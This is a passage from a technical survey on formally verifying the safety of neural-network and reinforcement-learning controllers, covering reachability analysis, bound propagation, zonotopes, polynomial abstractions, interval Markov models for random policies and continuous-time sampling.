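Luna also runs backward passes from the hidden layers to tighten the ranges from step 1. It skips passes that cannot help, such as the one for a layer with no unstable units.

The slope $\alpha$ matters a great deal. A network can compute $-0.5x$ with two units, as $u = -0.5\max(x, 0) + 0.5\max(-x, 0)$. For $x$ between −1 and 1 both units are unstable. An upper bound uses the lower line for the unit with the negative weight and the upper line for the other:

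$$u \le -0.5\alpha x + 0.25(1 - x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x + u \le 0.25 + (0.75 - 0.5\alpha)\,x \le 1 - 0.5\alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the bound on the next state is 1, which is too loose to show that the controller reduces $x$. With $\alpha = 1$, the bound is 0.5, which is exact. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can search for a good one without making the proof invalid.

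But the best slope for the network alone, $\alpha = 0$, is the worst one for the closed loop. It bounds $u$ by 0.5, its true maximum, while $\alpha = 1$ gives 1. The search should therefore optimize the bound on the next state. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes this possible by putting policy and plant into one *computation graph*, a diagram of elementary operations through which the verifier propagates its bounds. The verifier also bounds curved operations, such as a sine, with a line above and a line below.

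Each such calculation still produces a box as the reachable set, so wrapping remains. Bounding several steps together and forming a box only at the end reduces it. In the rotation example, two steps turn the square by 90 degrees, so it fits the original box again and the error disappears. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) bounds an entire run this way. Its graph contains one copy of the controller and plant for every step, so bounding it takes more computation than going one step at a time.

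Network size also limits verification. Nath and colleagues wanted guarantees for motion planners with millions of parameters, but they report that verification tools of this kind handle only a few hundred units. They therefore fix a plan in advance and verify a small network, with at most 100 units, that keeps the machine close to it. They computed reachable sets this way for a quadcopter model with 12 state variables. The guarantee covers only the small controller following that plan, not other plans the large network might produce.

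### Exact encodings

The mixed-integer programs of the basic procedure also preserve the dependence of the output on the state. Each program contains the state, the output and the next state, so it never combines $x = 1$ with the output for $x = -1$. For the two-unit network above, it finds the exact range of −0.5 to 0.5.

Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, use such programs for plants with curved equations. They enclose each curved term in a chain of small polyhedra, then minimise and maximise every state variable at the next step. The resulting bounds form a box, so wrapping affects this method too. Encoding several steps in one program reduces the wrapping, but each extra step adds another copy of the network and the plant to the program.

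Solvers often run out of time on large programs, and the proof is then valid only if the analysis uses the limit the solver has proved rather than the best solution it has found. Suppose the solver has found a state with a speed of 9 m/s and has proved that no reachable state exceeds 11 m/s. The computed reachable set must extend to 11 m/s, because states faster than 9 m/s may be reachable. The FABRIC results use these proven limits.

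Li and colleagues prefer bound propagation because exact solvers make little use of graphics processors and handle only some kinds of functions. Their verifier can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

### Working backward from the unsafe set

The same programs can also be used to work backward from unsafe states. The analysis constrains the next state to lie in the unsafe set, then finds the lowest and highest values of each variable in the present state. The resulting box contains every state from which some allowed disturbance could lead to an unsafe state in one step.

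The forward analysis starts with a small box of states, but the backward analysis has to consider the whole region in which the system might operate. Over such a large region, the enclosures of the curved terms are loose. FABRIC therefore uses the box it has just found as a new, smaller region, recalculates the enclosures and solves the programs again. It stops when a round hardly reduces the volume, or after ten rounds. For a model of a rotating aircraft with six state variables, this refinement reduced the volume of the final box by a factor of about 200. For the smallest of three controllers, it also raised the computing time from 78 seconds to 19 minutes.

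FABRIC then combines the two directions by calculating forward for $F$ steps from the start states and backward for $B$ steps from the unsafe set. The system is safe for $F + B$ steps if no forward set touches the unsafe set and the last forward set touches none of the backward sets. If a run became unsafe in its last $B$ steps, its state at step $F$ would lie in both the last forward set and one of the backward sets. The sets in both directions must be over-approximations, because leaving out a state in either direction could hide an unsafe run.

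The table shows how long the safety proofs took for three controllers of different sizes on each problem.

| Problem | Steps forward + backward | Forward only | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, a moving cart | 15 + 5 | 2 to 3 s | 6 to 9 s |
| Unicycle, a simplified car | 47 + 3 | 1,158 to 2,928 s | 260 to 409 s |
| Attitude, a rotating aircraft | 8 + 2 | 5,823 to 7,223 s | 3,459 to 4,182 s |

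On the easy cart problem, the backward calculation took more time than it saved. For the car, replacing only the last three of 50 forward steps made the proof four to seven times faster. If the proof must also show that the system reaches a goal, a forward analysis can check both requirements in one run, while FABRIC needs an additional backward calculation. Even with that calculation included, FABRIC was at least twice as fast as the forward analysis for the car, but it took about twice as long for the aircraft. The controllers had learned by imitating a conventional controller, not by reinforcement learning. The method does not depend on how the controllers were trained, but the running times might.

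### Zonotopes and star sets

Wrapping comes from the box, so another remedy is a more flexible shape. A *zonotope* describes a set through symbols that each range from −1 to 1:

$$x = c + \alpha_1 g_1 + \alpha_2 g_2 + \dots + \alpha_m g_m$$

Here $c$ is the centre, and the vectors $g_i$ give the directions in which the set extends. Rotating $c$ and every $g_i$ rotates the zonotope exactly, so the square in the rotation example returns to its original size after eight steps.

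Symbols also track how quantities depend on each other. If $x = \alpha_1$ and $u = -0.5\alpha_1$, then $x + u$ correctly comes out as $0.5\alpha_1$. Unstable units introduce some error because a zonotope cannot represent the bend in their output exactly. Between −1 and 1, $\max(s, 0)$ stays within 0.25 of the line $0.25 + 0.5s$, so the analysis writes it as that line plus $0.25\beta$, where $\beta$ is a new symbol. For the two-unit network, this gives a next state between −0.75 and 0.75. Every unstable unit adds a symbol at every step, so tools eventually replace the least important terms with a box to keep the calculation manageable. This brings back some wrapping.

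A *star set* has the same form, but its symbols must also satisfy a list of linear constraints. The analysis can therefore follow an unstable unit exactly by cutting the star where the unit's input is zero and continuing with two stars, one for each side. With $n$ unstable units there may be $2^n$ stars.

*Hybrid zonotopes* keep all these pieces in a single description by including some symbols that may only be −1 or 1. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses them to compute exact reachable sets in both directions. To limit the computation, the user can cap the number of two-valued symbols. The method ranks the unstable units by the area of the triangle that would enclose each one's output, which is $|l|h/2$ for inputs from $l$ to $h$, and replaces some units with their triangles until the cap is met. The paper models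 the plant as a neural network too, so the exact sets are exact for that network, not for the real plant it approximates.

### Polynomials for curved controllers

Many controllers use smooth functions such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which maps any number to between −1 and 1. These functions can produce curved sets, which a zonotope can only approximate because its faces are flat. A *Taylor model* can describe curved sets using polynomials in the symbols, plus an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the polynomials' error. A *polynomial zonotope* can also describe curved sets because it allows products and powers of symbols.

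These descriptions work best when the state and action share symbols. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses CROWN to turn a Taylor model of the state into a Taylor model of the action in the same symbols, then follows the plant's continuous motion until the next decision.

The remainder is also a box, however, and it grows from step to step. *Shrink wrapping* absorbs it by slightly enlarging the polynomial part. But according to *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026), the usual form of this technique tends to add significant error when there are many variables. The systems in that paper have many because the controller solves an optimisation problem by repeated small improvements, and the analysis has to track the controller's intermediate values. The paper proposes applying shrink wrapping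 separately to these values and to the physical state.

The type of polynomial also affects the approximation error. A Taylor polynomial matches a function as closely as possible at one point, while a Chebyshev polynomial approximates it over a whole interval. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares the two for the sigmoid function, $1/(1 + e^{-x})$. The sigmoid's Taylor series around zero converges only for inputs within $\pi$ of zero, because the function becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers $\pm\pi i$. Beyond that distance, raising the degree makes the approximation worse. Between −4 and 4, a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 is wrong by up to 3.46, even though the sigmoid always lies between 0 and 1. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree is wrong by at most 0.00044.

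For tanh, the limit is only $\pi/2$ (about 1.57), and steeper functions have lower limits. The limit is lowest when the interval is centred on the point where the controller switches from one behaviour to the other.

The advantage of Chebyshev polynomials is much smaller in closed loops. On the TORA benchmark with its usual start states, Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials gave results that agreed to eight digits. To find a difference, Xie and Alanwar enlarged the set of start states. The Taylor version failed when the set was 76 times its usual width, and the Chebyshev version failed at 102 times. With a tanh controller, they failed at 108 and 181 times. On most of the other systems, the Chebyshev version could handle start sets 2 to 22 percent wider than the Taylor version could. An earlier comparison had shown a larger advantage, but much of it disappeared when Xie and Alanwar gave the Taylor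 version better error bounds.

A small gain can still decide whether a proof succeeds. On two constructed systems, the Chebyshev version proved a start set safe for which the Taylor version gave no answer. The remaining obstacle is wrapping, the error added when each step puts part of the result into a box. With polynomials of high degree, wrapping eventually made both versions fail on systems whose true reachable sets stay small. The proofs also cover only a fixed-step model of the plant.

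### Rounding the action

One shortcut is to round the action to a grid and use a method for a finite set of actions. *Spatio-temporal Value Semantics-based Abstraction for Dense Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nie, Du and Zhao, 2024) does this for driving, where acceleration typically ranges from −8 to 3 m/s². A grid with a spacing of 0.5 m/s² would reduce this range to 23 values.

If the car still executes the unrounded output, its acceleration may differ from the analysed one by up to 0.25 m/s². After five seconds, a constant error of this size puts the car $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.25 \times 5^2 \approx 3.1$ metres from its analysed position. An analysis that ignores the error could therefore miss a crash.

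Rounding is sound in two cases. One is when the machine really executes the rounded action. The designer adds a rounding step after the network, and the analysis includes it. With a spacing of $g$, the controller chooses the value $kg$ when

$$kg - \tfrac{g}{2} \;\le\; u(x) \;\le\; kg + \tfrac{g}{2}$$

These are linear constraints, so the basic procedure can treat each value as a separate action. But the rounded controller may drive less smoothly and needs its own performance tests. The number of cases also multiplies with each added output, so a robot with three motors and 23 values for each has 12,167 combinations.

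The other sound option leaves the controller unchanged and adds the rounding error to the model as a disturbance. The modeled plant receives $kg + d$, where $d$ may be anything from $-g/2$ to $g/2$. The proof covers the original controller because its true output is always one of these values. A finer grid makes the disturbance smaller but creates more cases.

Nie and colleagues do neither when they define the abstract model. They recommend choosing a grid fine enough that the rounded and original actions lead to similar next states. They also calculate each transition probability as a weighted average over the states and actions it represents. An average can hide one very dangerous state among many harmless ones, so a low crash probability in the model is not an upper bound for the real controller. The model may help with designing a controller, but it cannot be used to prove that the controller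 is safe.

### Splitting the problem

When a set is too coarse for a proof, the analysis can cut it into pieces and handle each separately. In the example of lost dependence, if the analysis divides the range from −1 to 1 into $n$ equal pieces and adds the separate ranges of state and action in each, the calculated next states reach up to $0.5 + 1/n$. This bound is 1.5 for the whole range, 1 for two pieces and 0.625 for eight, while the true maximum is 0.5. Eight pieces are easy to handle for one variable, but dividing each of six variables into eight pieces produces 262,144 boxes.

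*Branch-and-bound* automates the splitting. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande et al.) describes how current network verifiers use it. The verifier bounds the whole problem, splits it if the result is inconclusive, and repeats this for each part until it has verified every part or found a real counterexample. Easy regions need only a few large boxes, so this often takes far fewer boxes than a regular grid.

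The verifier can split either the input set or an unstable unit. Splitting a unit creates two subproblems, one where its input $s \ge 0$ and one where $s \le 0$. This alone may not improve the bounds, because ordinary bound propagation still allows every $x$ in the original box. In the two-unit network, the first unit's input is $x$ itself. In the subproblem where $x \ge 0$, that unit outputs exactly $x$ and the other outputs at least zero, so the next state is at least $0.5x$. If the method still allows $x$ to go down to −1, it gets a lower bound of −0.5, although the true minimum in this subproblem is 0.

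A method called $\beta$-CROWN brings the missing condition into the bounds. It subtracts $\beta s$ from the quantity it is bounding, where $\beta$ is not negative. Within the subproblem $\beta s$ is never negative either, so a lower bound for the reduced quantity also holds for the original one. In the example, with $\beta = 0.5$,

$$x + u \;\ge\; x + u - 0.5x \;\ge\; 0.5x - 0.5x = 0$$

which is exact. The verifier searches for good values of $\beta$ and of the slopes $\alpha$ at the same time.

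Splitting the start set makes most sense when only a few state variables cause the trouble. Splitting units is more promising when the state has many variables but only a few units are unstable.

Splitting is an inefficient way to reduce wrapping. In the rotation example, each small square also becomes 16 times as wide over eight steps. With $n$ pieces along each side, the combined result is $1 + 15/n$ times as wide as the true set. Getting within 10 percent of the true width would take 150 pieces along each side, or 22,500 squares, while a single zonotope gives the exact answer. A better shape or a calculation over several steps should therefore be tried before splitting.

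A better approximation can also slightly reduce the number of pieces the start set must be split into. On one system that Xie and Alanwar tested, the Taylor version needed two pieces for a start set that the Chebyshev version handled whole. For larger start sets, the Taylor version needed three pieces to the Chebyshev version's two, and four to its three.

### What tanh does to the guarantee

Many reinforcement learning policies pass their output through tanh to keep it within the limits of the motor or brake. Using tanh changes what verification can achieve, even in theory. For a network of rectified linear units, an exact algorithm can always decide whether some input from a given set leads to a forbidden output, provided that linear constraints describe both the input set and the forbidden outputs. The problem is NP-complete, so every known algorithm may need exponential time in the worst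 case.

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that verifying networks with functions such as tanh and the sigmoid is equivalent to a problem that the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. The problem was still open when they wrote, so nobody knew whether any algorithm could verify all such networks exactly.

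Proofs about tanh controllers are still sound, because the methods in this section enclose tanh between simpler functions, and a proof that holds for the enclosure also holds for tanh. The difficulty is with cases that have no margin, such as an output that just touches the forbidden region. Isac and colleagues point out that if a small error is acceptable, finding the range of a network's output is NP-complete again, for both smooth functions and rectified linear units.

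If tanh appears only at the network's output, some questions about the network alone can still be solved exactly. Tanh is increasing, so the action exceeds 0.5 exactly when the input to tanh exceeds about 0.549, and that input comes from a network of rectified linear units. This is not enough in a closed loop, because the tanh output moves the plant and so affects everything the network observes later.

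A designer can avoid the issue by cutting the output off at the limits instead of squashing it smoothly. Two rectified linear units do this exactly:

$$\max(s + 1, 0) - \max(s - 1, 0) - 1$$

The cut-off version of tanh equals $s$ when $s$ is between −1 and 1, −1 below that range and 1 above it. Replacing tanh with it in a finished policy changes the policy's actions. At $s = 1$, for example, tanh gives 0.76 and the cut-off version gives 1. The designer should therefore choose the cut-off version before training.

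## Controllers that draw continuous actions at random

A network with tanh at its output still gives the same action whenever it observes the same state. Many reinforcement learning policies instead draw each continuous action from a normal distribution, the bell curve:

$$u = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the mean, $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation, which measures the spread, and $\varepsilon$ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, the network outputs the mean, while the standard deviation is either another output or a fixed setting. According to *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a controller for a flexible beam, such a *Gaussian policy* encourages exploration and also helps in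 training, because the bell curve's smooth formula lets the training algorithm calculate how a change in the weights would change an action's probability.

### The mean or a random draw

After training, the designer can deploy a controller that always takes the mean action or one that keeps drawing actions at random. The first is deterministic, so the methods for continuous actions apply to it directly, but a proof about one version does not cover the other.

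Suppose the mean action always leaves the state 0.2 short of the unsafe set, and random draws shift the state with a standard deviation of 0.1. A controller that always takes the mean action is safe, but a random draw has a 2.3 percent chance of putting the state in the unsafe set. If the margin stays the same for 100 steps, the chance of this happening at least once is 90 percent.

A controller that draws its actions at random can also be safer than one that always takes the mean action. If the mean action steers a small robot straight into a post 2 centimetres wide, the mean controller always hits it. Random draws that spread the robot's position by 10 centimetres reduce the chance of a hit to 8 percent. A low bound on the random controller's chance of failure therefore doesn't show that the mean controller is safe.

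*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) makes a similar distinction for policies with a finite list of actions. An earlier method checked only the most likely action in each state, while this paper's method includes every action with a probability above zero. To judge a proof, a reader needs to know whether the machine always takes the most likely action or draws its actions at random.

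### What breaks when the action is a random number

Bacci and Parker's finite model gives each action a separate probability, so it does not work for a Gaussian policy. Under a Gaussian policy, each exact action has probability zero, and only a range of actions has a positive probability (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026).

The bell curve also extends without limit, so an analysis can usually only bound the chance of a crash within a given number of steps, as with unbounded disturbances. The time limit matters because, if the chance of a crash at each step never falls below some positive number, the controller will eventually crash with probability 1.

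Motors have limits, and many controllers *clip* the draw, replacing any value beyond a limit with the limit. The limits can then have a large probability of their own. If the draw comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the upper limit is 1, then 31 percent of draws give an action of exactly 1. A calculation that integrates the normal density only between the limits would miss these draws, and its bound on the risk could be too low.

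*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another option, passing the draw through tanh. This doesn't pile up probability at the action limits, and the probabilities remain easy to calculate because tanh is increasing.

Clipping and tanh both make a yes-or-no proof possible again, but the proof must cover every action within the limits at every step. Few controllers would pass, because the proof uses almost nothing the policy has learned.

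### Bounding the chance of moving between cells

The remedy is to attach probabilities to regions of the state space instead of actions. The analysis divides the state space into cells. For each pair of cells $q$ and $q'$, it bounds the probability of moving from the first to the second in one step:

$$\check{P}(q, q') \le \min_{x \in q} \Pr(x_{\text{next}} \in q' \mid x), \qquad \hat{P}(q, q') \ge \max_{x \in q} \Pr(x_{\text{next}} \in q' \mid x)$$

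The cells and these intervals form an IMDP with finitely many states, even though each real state has infinitely many successors.

In the earlier plant, the next state is $x + u$. If the policy draws $u$ from a normal distribution with mean $-0.5x$ and standard deviation 0.1, the next state has mean $0.5x$ and the same standard deviation. For $x$ between 0.8 and 1.0, that mean lies between 0.4 and 0.5, so 0.7 is 3 standard deviations above the mean at $x = 0.8$ and 2 at $x = 1.0$. The probability that the next state exceeds 0.7 therefore lies between 0.00135 and 0.0228.

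The highest or lowest probability can occur inside the cell. From the same cell, the chance of landing between 0.4 and 0.5 is 0.34 at both ends but 0.38 at $x = 0.9$, where the mean is in the middle of the target, so an analysis that checked only the ends would be unsound. With a fixed spread, the probability of landing in an interval is highest when the mean is as close as possible to the interval's centre and lowest when it is as far away as possible.

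If the controller is a neural network, bound propagation can supply the range of the mean. As before, it should bound the next state and not just the action. In the example, adding separate ranges would put the next mean between 0.3 and 0.6, and the upper bound on the probability of landing above 0.7 would be 0.16, seven times too high. If the network also outputs the spread, the analysis must bound the spread too and use the worst combination of mean and spread. For example, when the mean is below 0.7, a larger spread makes landing above 0.7 more likely.

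### How the bounds loosen over many steps

*Robust value iteration* turns the one-step intervals into a bound for many steps. As before, $V_k(q)$ is the worst-case probability of failing within $k$ steps from cell $q$, which is always 1 for a cell that contains an unsafe state. For every other cell, $V_0$ is 0 and

$$V_{k+1}(q) = \max_{p} \sum_{q'} p(q')\, V_k(q')$$

where the imaginary opponent chooses the probabilities $p(q')$ from their intervals. The maximum is easy to find. The algorithm first gives every cell its lower bound, then hands the remaining probability to the most dangerous cells, each up to its upper bound.

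Suppose now that states beyond ±0.7 are unsafe and that the model groups all the states in between into one cell. The worst state is at the edge, where the mean of the next state is 0.35 and the chance of failure in one step is 0.00023. The model does not record where in the cell the state is, so in the worst case it is back at the edge before every step. The bound on the chance of failure within $k$ steps is therefore $1 - (1 - 0.00023)^k$.

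Cutting the cell at ±0.35 makes a large difference. The state can then move from the middle cell to the outer cells with a probability of at most 4 percent per step, and only the outer cells carry the 0.00023 risk. The bounds for a start in the middle are:

| Steps | One safe cell | Three safe cells |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23% | 0.014% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 0.17% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 1.7% |

The true risk over 1,000 steps is below two in a million. Smaller cells would bring the bound closer to the true risk, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

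The same growth occurs in finite models. *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes* (Zacchia Lun, Wheatley and colleagues, 2018) cites a theorem that if the one-step behaviour of two states matches to within an error $e$, the probabilities of what follows may differ by up to $1 - (1-e)^k$ after $k$ steps. An error of 1 percent can grow to 63 percent after 100 steps.

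### Checking a trained network

No published proof appears to directly bound the risk from a trained neural Gaussian policy's random draws. Related work usually places the randomness outside the policy. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) treats the plant's motion as random, and *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) states its verification problem for a deterministic policy.

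*Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is the closest match to this setting. It verifies a fixed network that controls a linear plant with normally distributed noise. The method bounds the probability of moving from one cell of the state space to another in one step. For a candidate bound $q$, a solver searches the first cell for a state from which the next state satisfies each of the second cell's face constraints, taken separately, with probability at least $q$. If no such state exists, $q$ is a valid upper bound. Bisection on $q$ finds a bound close to the smallest one this test can give.

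Checking the faces separately gives a valid upper bound, but the bound can be loose. In the example above, with the target between 0.4 and 0.5, it is 0.69, while the true maximum is 0.38. Sun and colleagues therefore add corrections, including one that merges two cells when no single state is likely to lead to both.

The method was tested on a simulated robot with a laser scanner and a network of 32 hidden units. The robot's next position was its present position plus the network's output plus noise. Replacing the noise with a Gaussian policy that had the network's output as its mean and the same fixed spread as the noise would produce exactly the same motion, so the bounds would hold for that policy as well. The bounds stayed above the failure rate in about 10,000 simulated runs, but the gap widened with the number of steps. As defined in the paper, each bound limits the chance of being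 in an unsafe position at step $k$, not at any step up to $k$. Adding the bounds for all the steps limits the chance of being in an unsafe position at any step of the run.

The methods for deterministic controllers can also bound the failure probability of a Gaussian policy. One can replace the random draw with $\mu(x) + d$, where $d$ may be anything up to 5 standard deviations in either direction, and use these methods to prove that the resulting system is safe for 1,000 steps. A single draw falls outside this range with a probability of about 0.0000006, so the Gaussian policy fails within 1,000 steps with a probability of at most 0.06 percent.

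This needs a large safety margin, because the proof must cover a disturbance that pushes as hard as possible in the same direction at every step. In the example, disturbances of 5 standard deviations could push the state almost to 1. If the unsafe set starts at 0.7, the proof can allow only 3.5 standard deviations, and the bound for 1,000 steps rises to 37 percent, which is worse than the bound from a single cell.

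### Models that choose the action themselves

In *Interval Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Action-Spaces*, Delimpaltadakis, Lahijanian and colleagues (2022) study IMDPs with continuous actions, where the limits of each probability interval depend on the action. Value iteration then requires finding the action with the best worst case. They prove that this search splits into simpler maximisations, one for each state of the model. If the limits depend linearly on the action and the action set has flat faces, some best action lies at a corner of the set, so checking the corners is enough.

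The approach was tested on a randomly generated model with 25 states and three action variables. Finding the best policy for ten steps took 2,212 seconds. Choosing from 27 random actions took about as long and lost an average of 5.2 percent of the reward in the worst-affected state. With 125 random actions, that loss was still 4.3 percent and the computation took 9,736 seconds.

These models are used to synthesise a policy, not to check a given network. The algorithm chooses one action for each cell and step, and its guarantee covers only the resulting policy. A trained network may choose different actions, and its actions may vary within a cell. To check a Gaussian policy, the analysis would have to consider the worst case over every mean and spread that the network can output in the cell, instead of searching for the best action.

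The method in *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (Riccardi, Badings and colleagues, 2026) leaves the controller more freedom. Each action in the model stands for a set of control inputs, and the probability intervals hold for every input in the set. The controller can choose any input in the permitted set without losing the guarantee, and the method uses this freedom to reduce energy use, for example, while the system runs.

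Such a guarantee could apply to a trained network if an open-loop proof showed that the network's output stays within the permitted set in every cell. Unclipped Gaussian draws would sometimes fall outside the set. The guarantee would hold for draws clipped to the set, because an average of probabilities within an interval is also within it.

### Intervals from data

If the plant's equations are unknown, the intervals can come from recorded transitions. The method in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) requires only noisy observations and a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast the next state can change as the present state or input changes.

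In the running example, the closed loop's Lipschitz constant is 0.5. If a run starts at 0.9 and lands at 0.62, any other start between 0.8 and 1.0 would have landed within 0.05 of 0.62 with the same random draw. That range, 0.57 to 0.67, is entirely below 0.7, so the sample counts as landing below 0.7 for the whole cell. If a run lands at 0.67 instead, other starts in the cell could have landed on either side of 0.7, so the sample raises the upper bound for both sides but neither lower bound. A standard statistical formula then turns the counts into intervals that hold with a chosen confidence.

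For a simulated car with two state variables, the method used 200 million samples and took 72 minutes to build a model with 144 states. The whole model is correct with at least 95 percent confidence. The guarantee was useless until Nazeri and colleagues divided each cell into smaller parts for the calculation.

A follow-up paper, *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026), estimates the probabilities for each state variable separately, which made it possible to handle a robot with four state variables and 810,000 cells. The model took 3.4 gigabytes, compared with 80 for the older method, which ran out of memory. The guaranteed probability of reaching the goal rose from 50 percent with 1,000 samples for each pair of cell and action to 87 percent with 25,000. Building the model with 25,000 samples per pair took more than two hours.

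Both methods design a controller from a finite set of inputs. To check a given Gaussian policy, one could instead record runs of that policy and treat its random draws as part of the noise. This would require a Lipschitz constant for the plant and policy together.

Estimating probabilities separately for each state variable requires the noise in each variable to be independent. A random acceleration changes position and velocity together, so multiplying their separate probabilities would be wrong. A change of variables sometimes helps. For a mass on a line whose acceleration is constant during each one-second step, the position minus half the velocity does not depend on the latest acceleration. However, an upright obstacle becomes slanted in the new variables, so it fits a grid of boxes less well.

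The intervals also depend on the Lipschitz constant, which *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists as a common requirement of such methods. If the value used is too small, the intervals may exclude the true probabilities. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) estimates a related constant from samples, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data, not for any particular data set.

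A transition that nobody has observed may still be possible, so many probability intervals start at zero but have a positive upper limit. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows that such intervals make it harder to verify requirements on endless runs, such as returning to a charger again and again. The imaginary opponent can remove a transition by setting its probability to zero, so some standard techniques for ordinary Markov decision processes no longer apply.

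Statistical testing does not need cells or Lipschitz constants. *CORE-RL* (2026) runs each policy 10,000 times at each of several noise levels and computes an upper bound on its failure rate. If none of 10,000 independent runs fails, the failure rate is below 0.03 percent with 95 percent confidence. This rate is an average over the start states used in the test, so the policy may still fail often from a few of them.

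## Continuous time: what happens between two decisions

A proof that checks safety only at separate time steps can miss a crash between them, even if the steps are made shorter. Suppose the gap between two vehicles over the next second is $1 - 4t + 4t^2$ metres, with $t$ in seconds. The gap is 1 metre at $t = 0$ and $t = 1$ but zero at $t = 0.5$, so checking once per second misses the collision. Checking every third of a second also misses it, because the gap is about 11 centimetres at both $t = 1/3$ and $t = 2/3$.

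A safety margin can cover the instants between checks. If the checks are $h$ seconds apart, every instant is within $h/2$ seconds of a check. If the gap also never changes faster than $L$ metres per second, it can shrink by at most $Lh/2$ metres from the nearest checked value, so the vehicles cannot touch if every checked gap is larger than that. Here $L$ is 4, so checks every 0.1 seconds need a margin of 20 centimetres. This only works if the checked states are correct, and a fixed-step model may compute them with small errors.

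### Euler steps and the real pendulum

The simplest way to turn a differential equation into steps is Euler's method, which assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step. For $dx/dt = f(x)$, it gives $x_{\text{next}} = x + h f(x)$, where $h$ is the length of the step. The 2021 cart-pole proofs of Bacci and colleagues apply to step-by-step equations of this kind, not to a physical pendulum.

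The error from Euler's method can make the model look safer than the real system. When a pole is nearly upright and nothing corrects it, its lean $x$ grows at a rate roughly proportional to $x$. In the standard cart-pole model the growth is close to $dx/dt = 4x$, which multiplies the lean by $e^4 \approx 54.6$ in one second. Euler steps of 0.02 seconds multiply it by only $1.08^{50} \approx 46.9$, so the pole in the model falls more slowly than the real one. With steps of 0.001 seconds the factor is 54.2.

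An earlier paper, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), simplifies the cart-pole equations further by replacing them with linear ones, which it describes as a good approximation while the pole's angle is small. It then proves safety for the first ten steps of the linear model.

A bound on the error can repair a stepwise proof. An Euler step of length $h$ is wrong by at most $h^2/2$ times the largest magnitude of the second derivative of $x$ during the step. For $dx/dt = -x$ with $x$ between 0 and 1, the second derivative is $x$, so a step of 0.1 seconds is wrong by at most 0.005. From $x = 1$, Euler's method gives 0.9 and the true value is 0.9048. The basic procedure can include this error as a disturbance. However, the bound must hold for every state the plant passes through during the step, so the analysis has to enclose those states anyway.

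### Holding the action or updating it continuously

What the plant does between two checks also depends on what the controller does. Most digital controllers use sample-and-hold control, which Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, write as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f\big(x(t),\, u(i\delta)\big) \qquad \text{for } i\delta \le t \le (i+1)\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the time between decisions and $u(i\delta)$ is the action chosen at decision $i$. The alternative is a policy that acts at every instant, so that the action at time $t$ depends on the state at time $t$.

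A controller that acts continuously may be safe when the same controller acting at intervals is not. Suppose $dx/dt = u$ and the policy is $u = -3x$. If the policy acts at every instant, $x$ shrinks to 5 percent of its value within a second. If it decides once per second and holds $u$ constant in between, $x$ goes from 1 to −2, then to 4, then to −8. With ten decisions per second, $x$ shrinks by 30 percent at each decision and the loop is stable again. A safety proof for the continuous controller therefore does not carry over to the sampled one unless it accounts for the sampling interval.

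### From one decision to the next

For sample-and-hold control, the analysis repeats four operations:

1. It takes the set of states possible at a decision and bounds the network's output on that set.
2. It adds the action to the state as extra variables with a rate of change of zero. This holds the action constant and preserves its dependence on the state at the decision.
3. It encloses every solution of the differential equation up to the next decision, usually in several shorter steps, and checks each enclosure against the unsafe set.
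4. It uses the enclosure for the final instant as the set of states for the next decision.

The third operation seems circular because how far the state moves depends on how fast it moves, which in turn depends on where it goes. The usual solution is to guess a box that the state stays inside and then check the guess.

Take $dx/dt = -x$, with $x$ between 0.9 and 1 at the start and a step of 0.1 seconds. Guess that $x$ stays between 0.8 and 1 throughout. Everywhere in that box, the rate of change is between −1 and −0.8. The states that these rates allow within 0.1 seconds are

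$$[0.9,\, 1] + [0,\, 0.1] \times [-1,\, -0.8] = [0.8,\, 1]$$

This range lies inside the guessed box, which proves the guess correct. To leave through the bottom, $x$ would have to fall by more than 0.1 while still inside the box. It falls at a speed of at most 1 there, so this would take more than 0.1 seconds. Leaving through the top is impossible because $x$ is falling everywhere in the box.

A guess of 0.85 to 1 fails the check, because the allowed states again go down to 0.8. The software then tries a larger box or a shorter step. Sometimes only a shorter step helps. For this equation, no box passes the check with a step of 1 second, because a larger box allows higher speeds, which require an even larger box.

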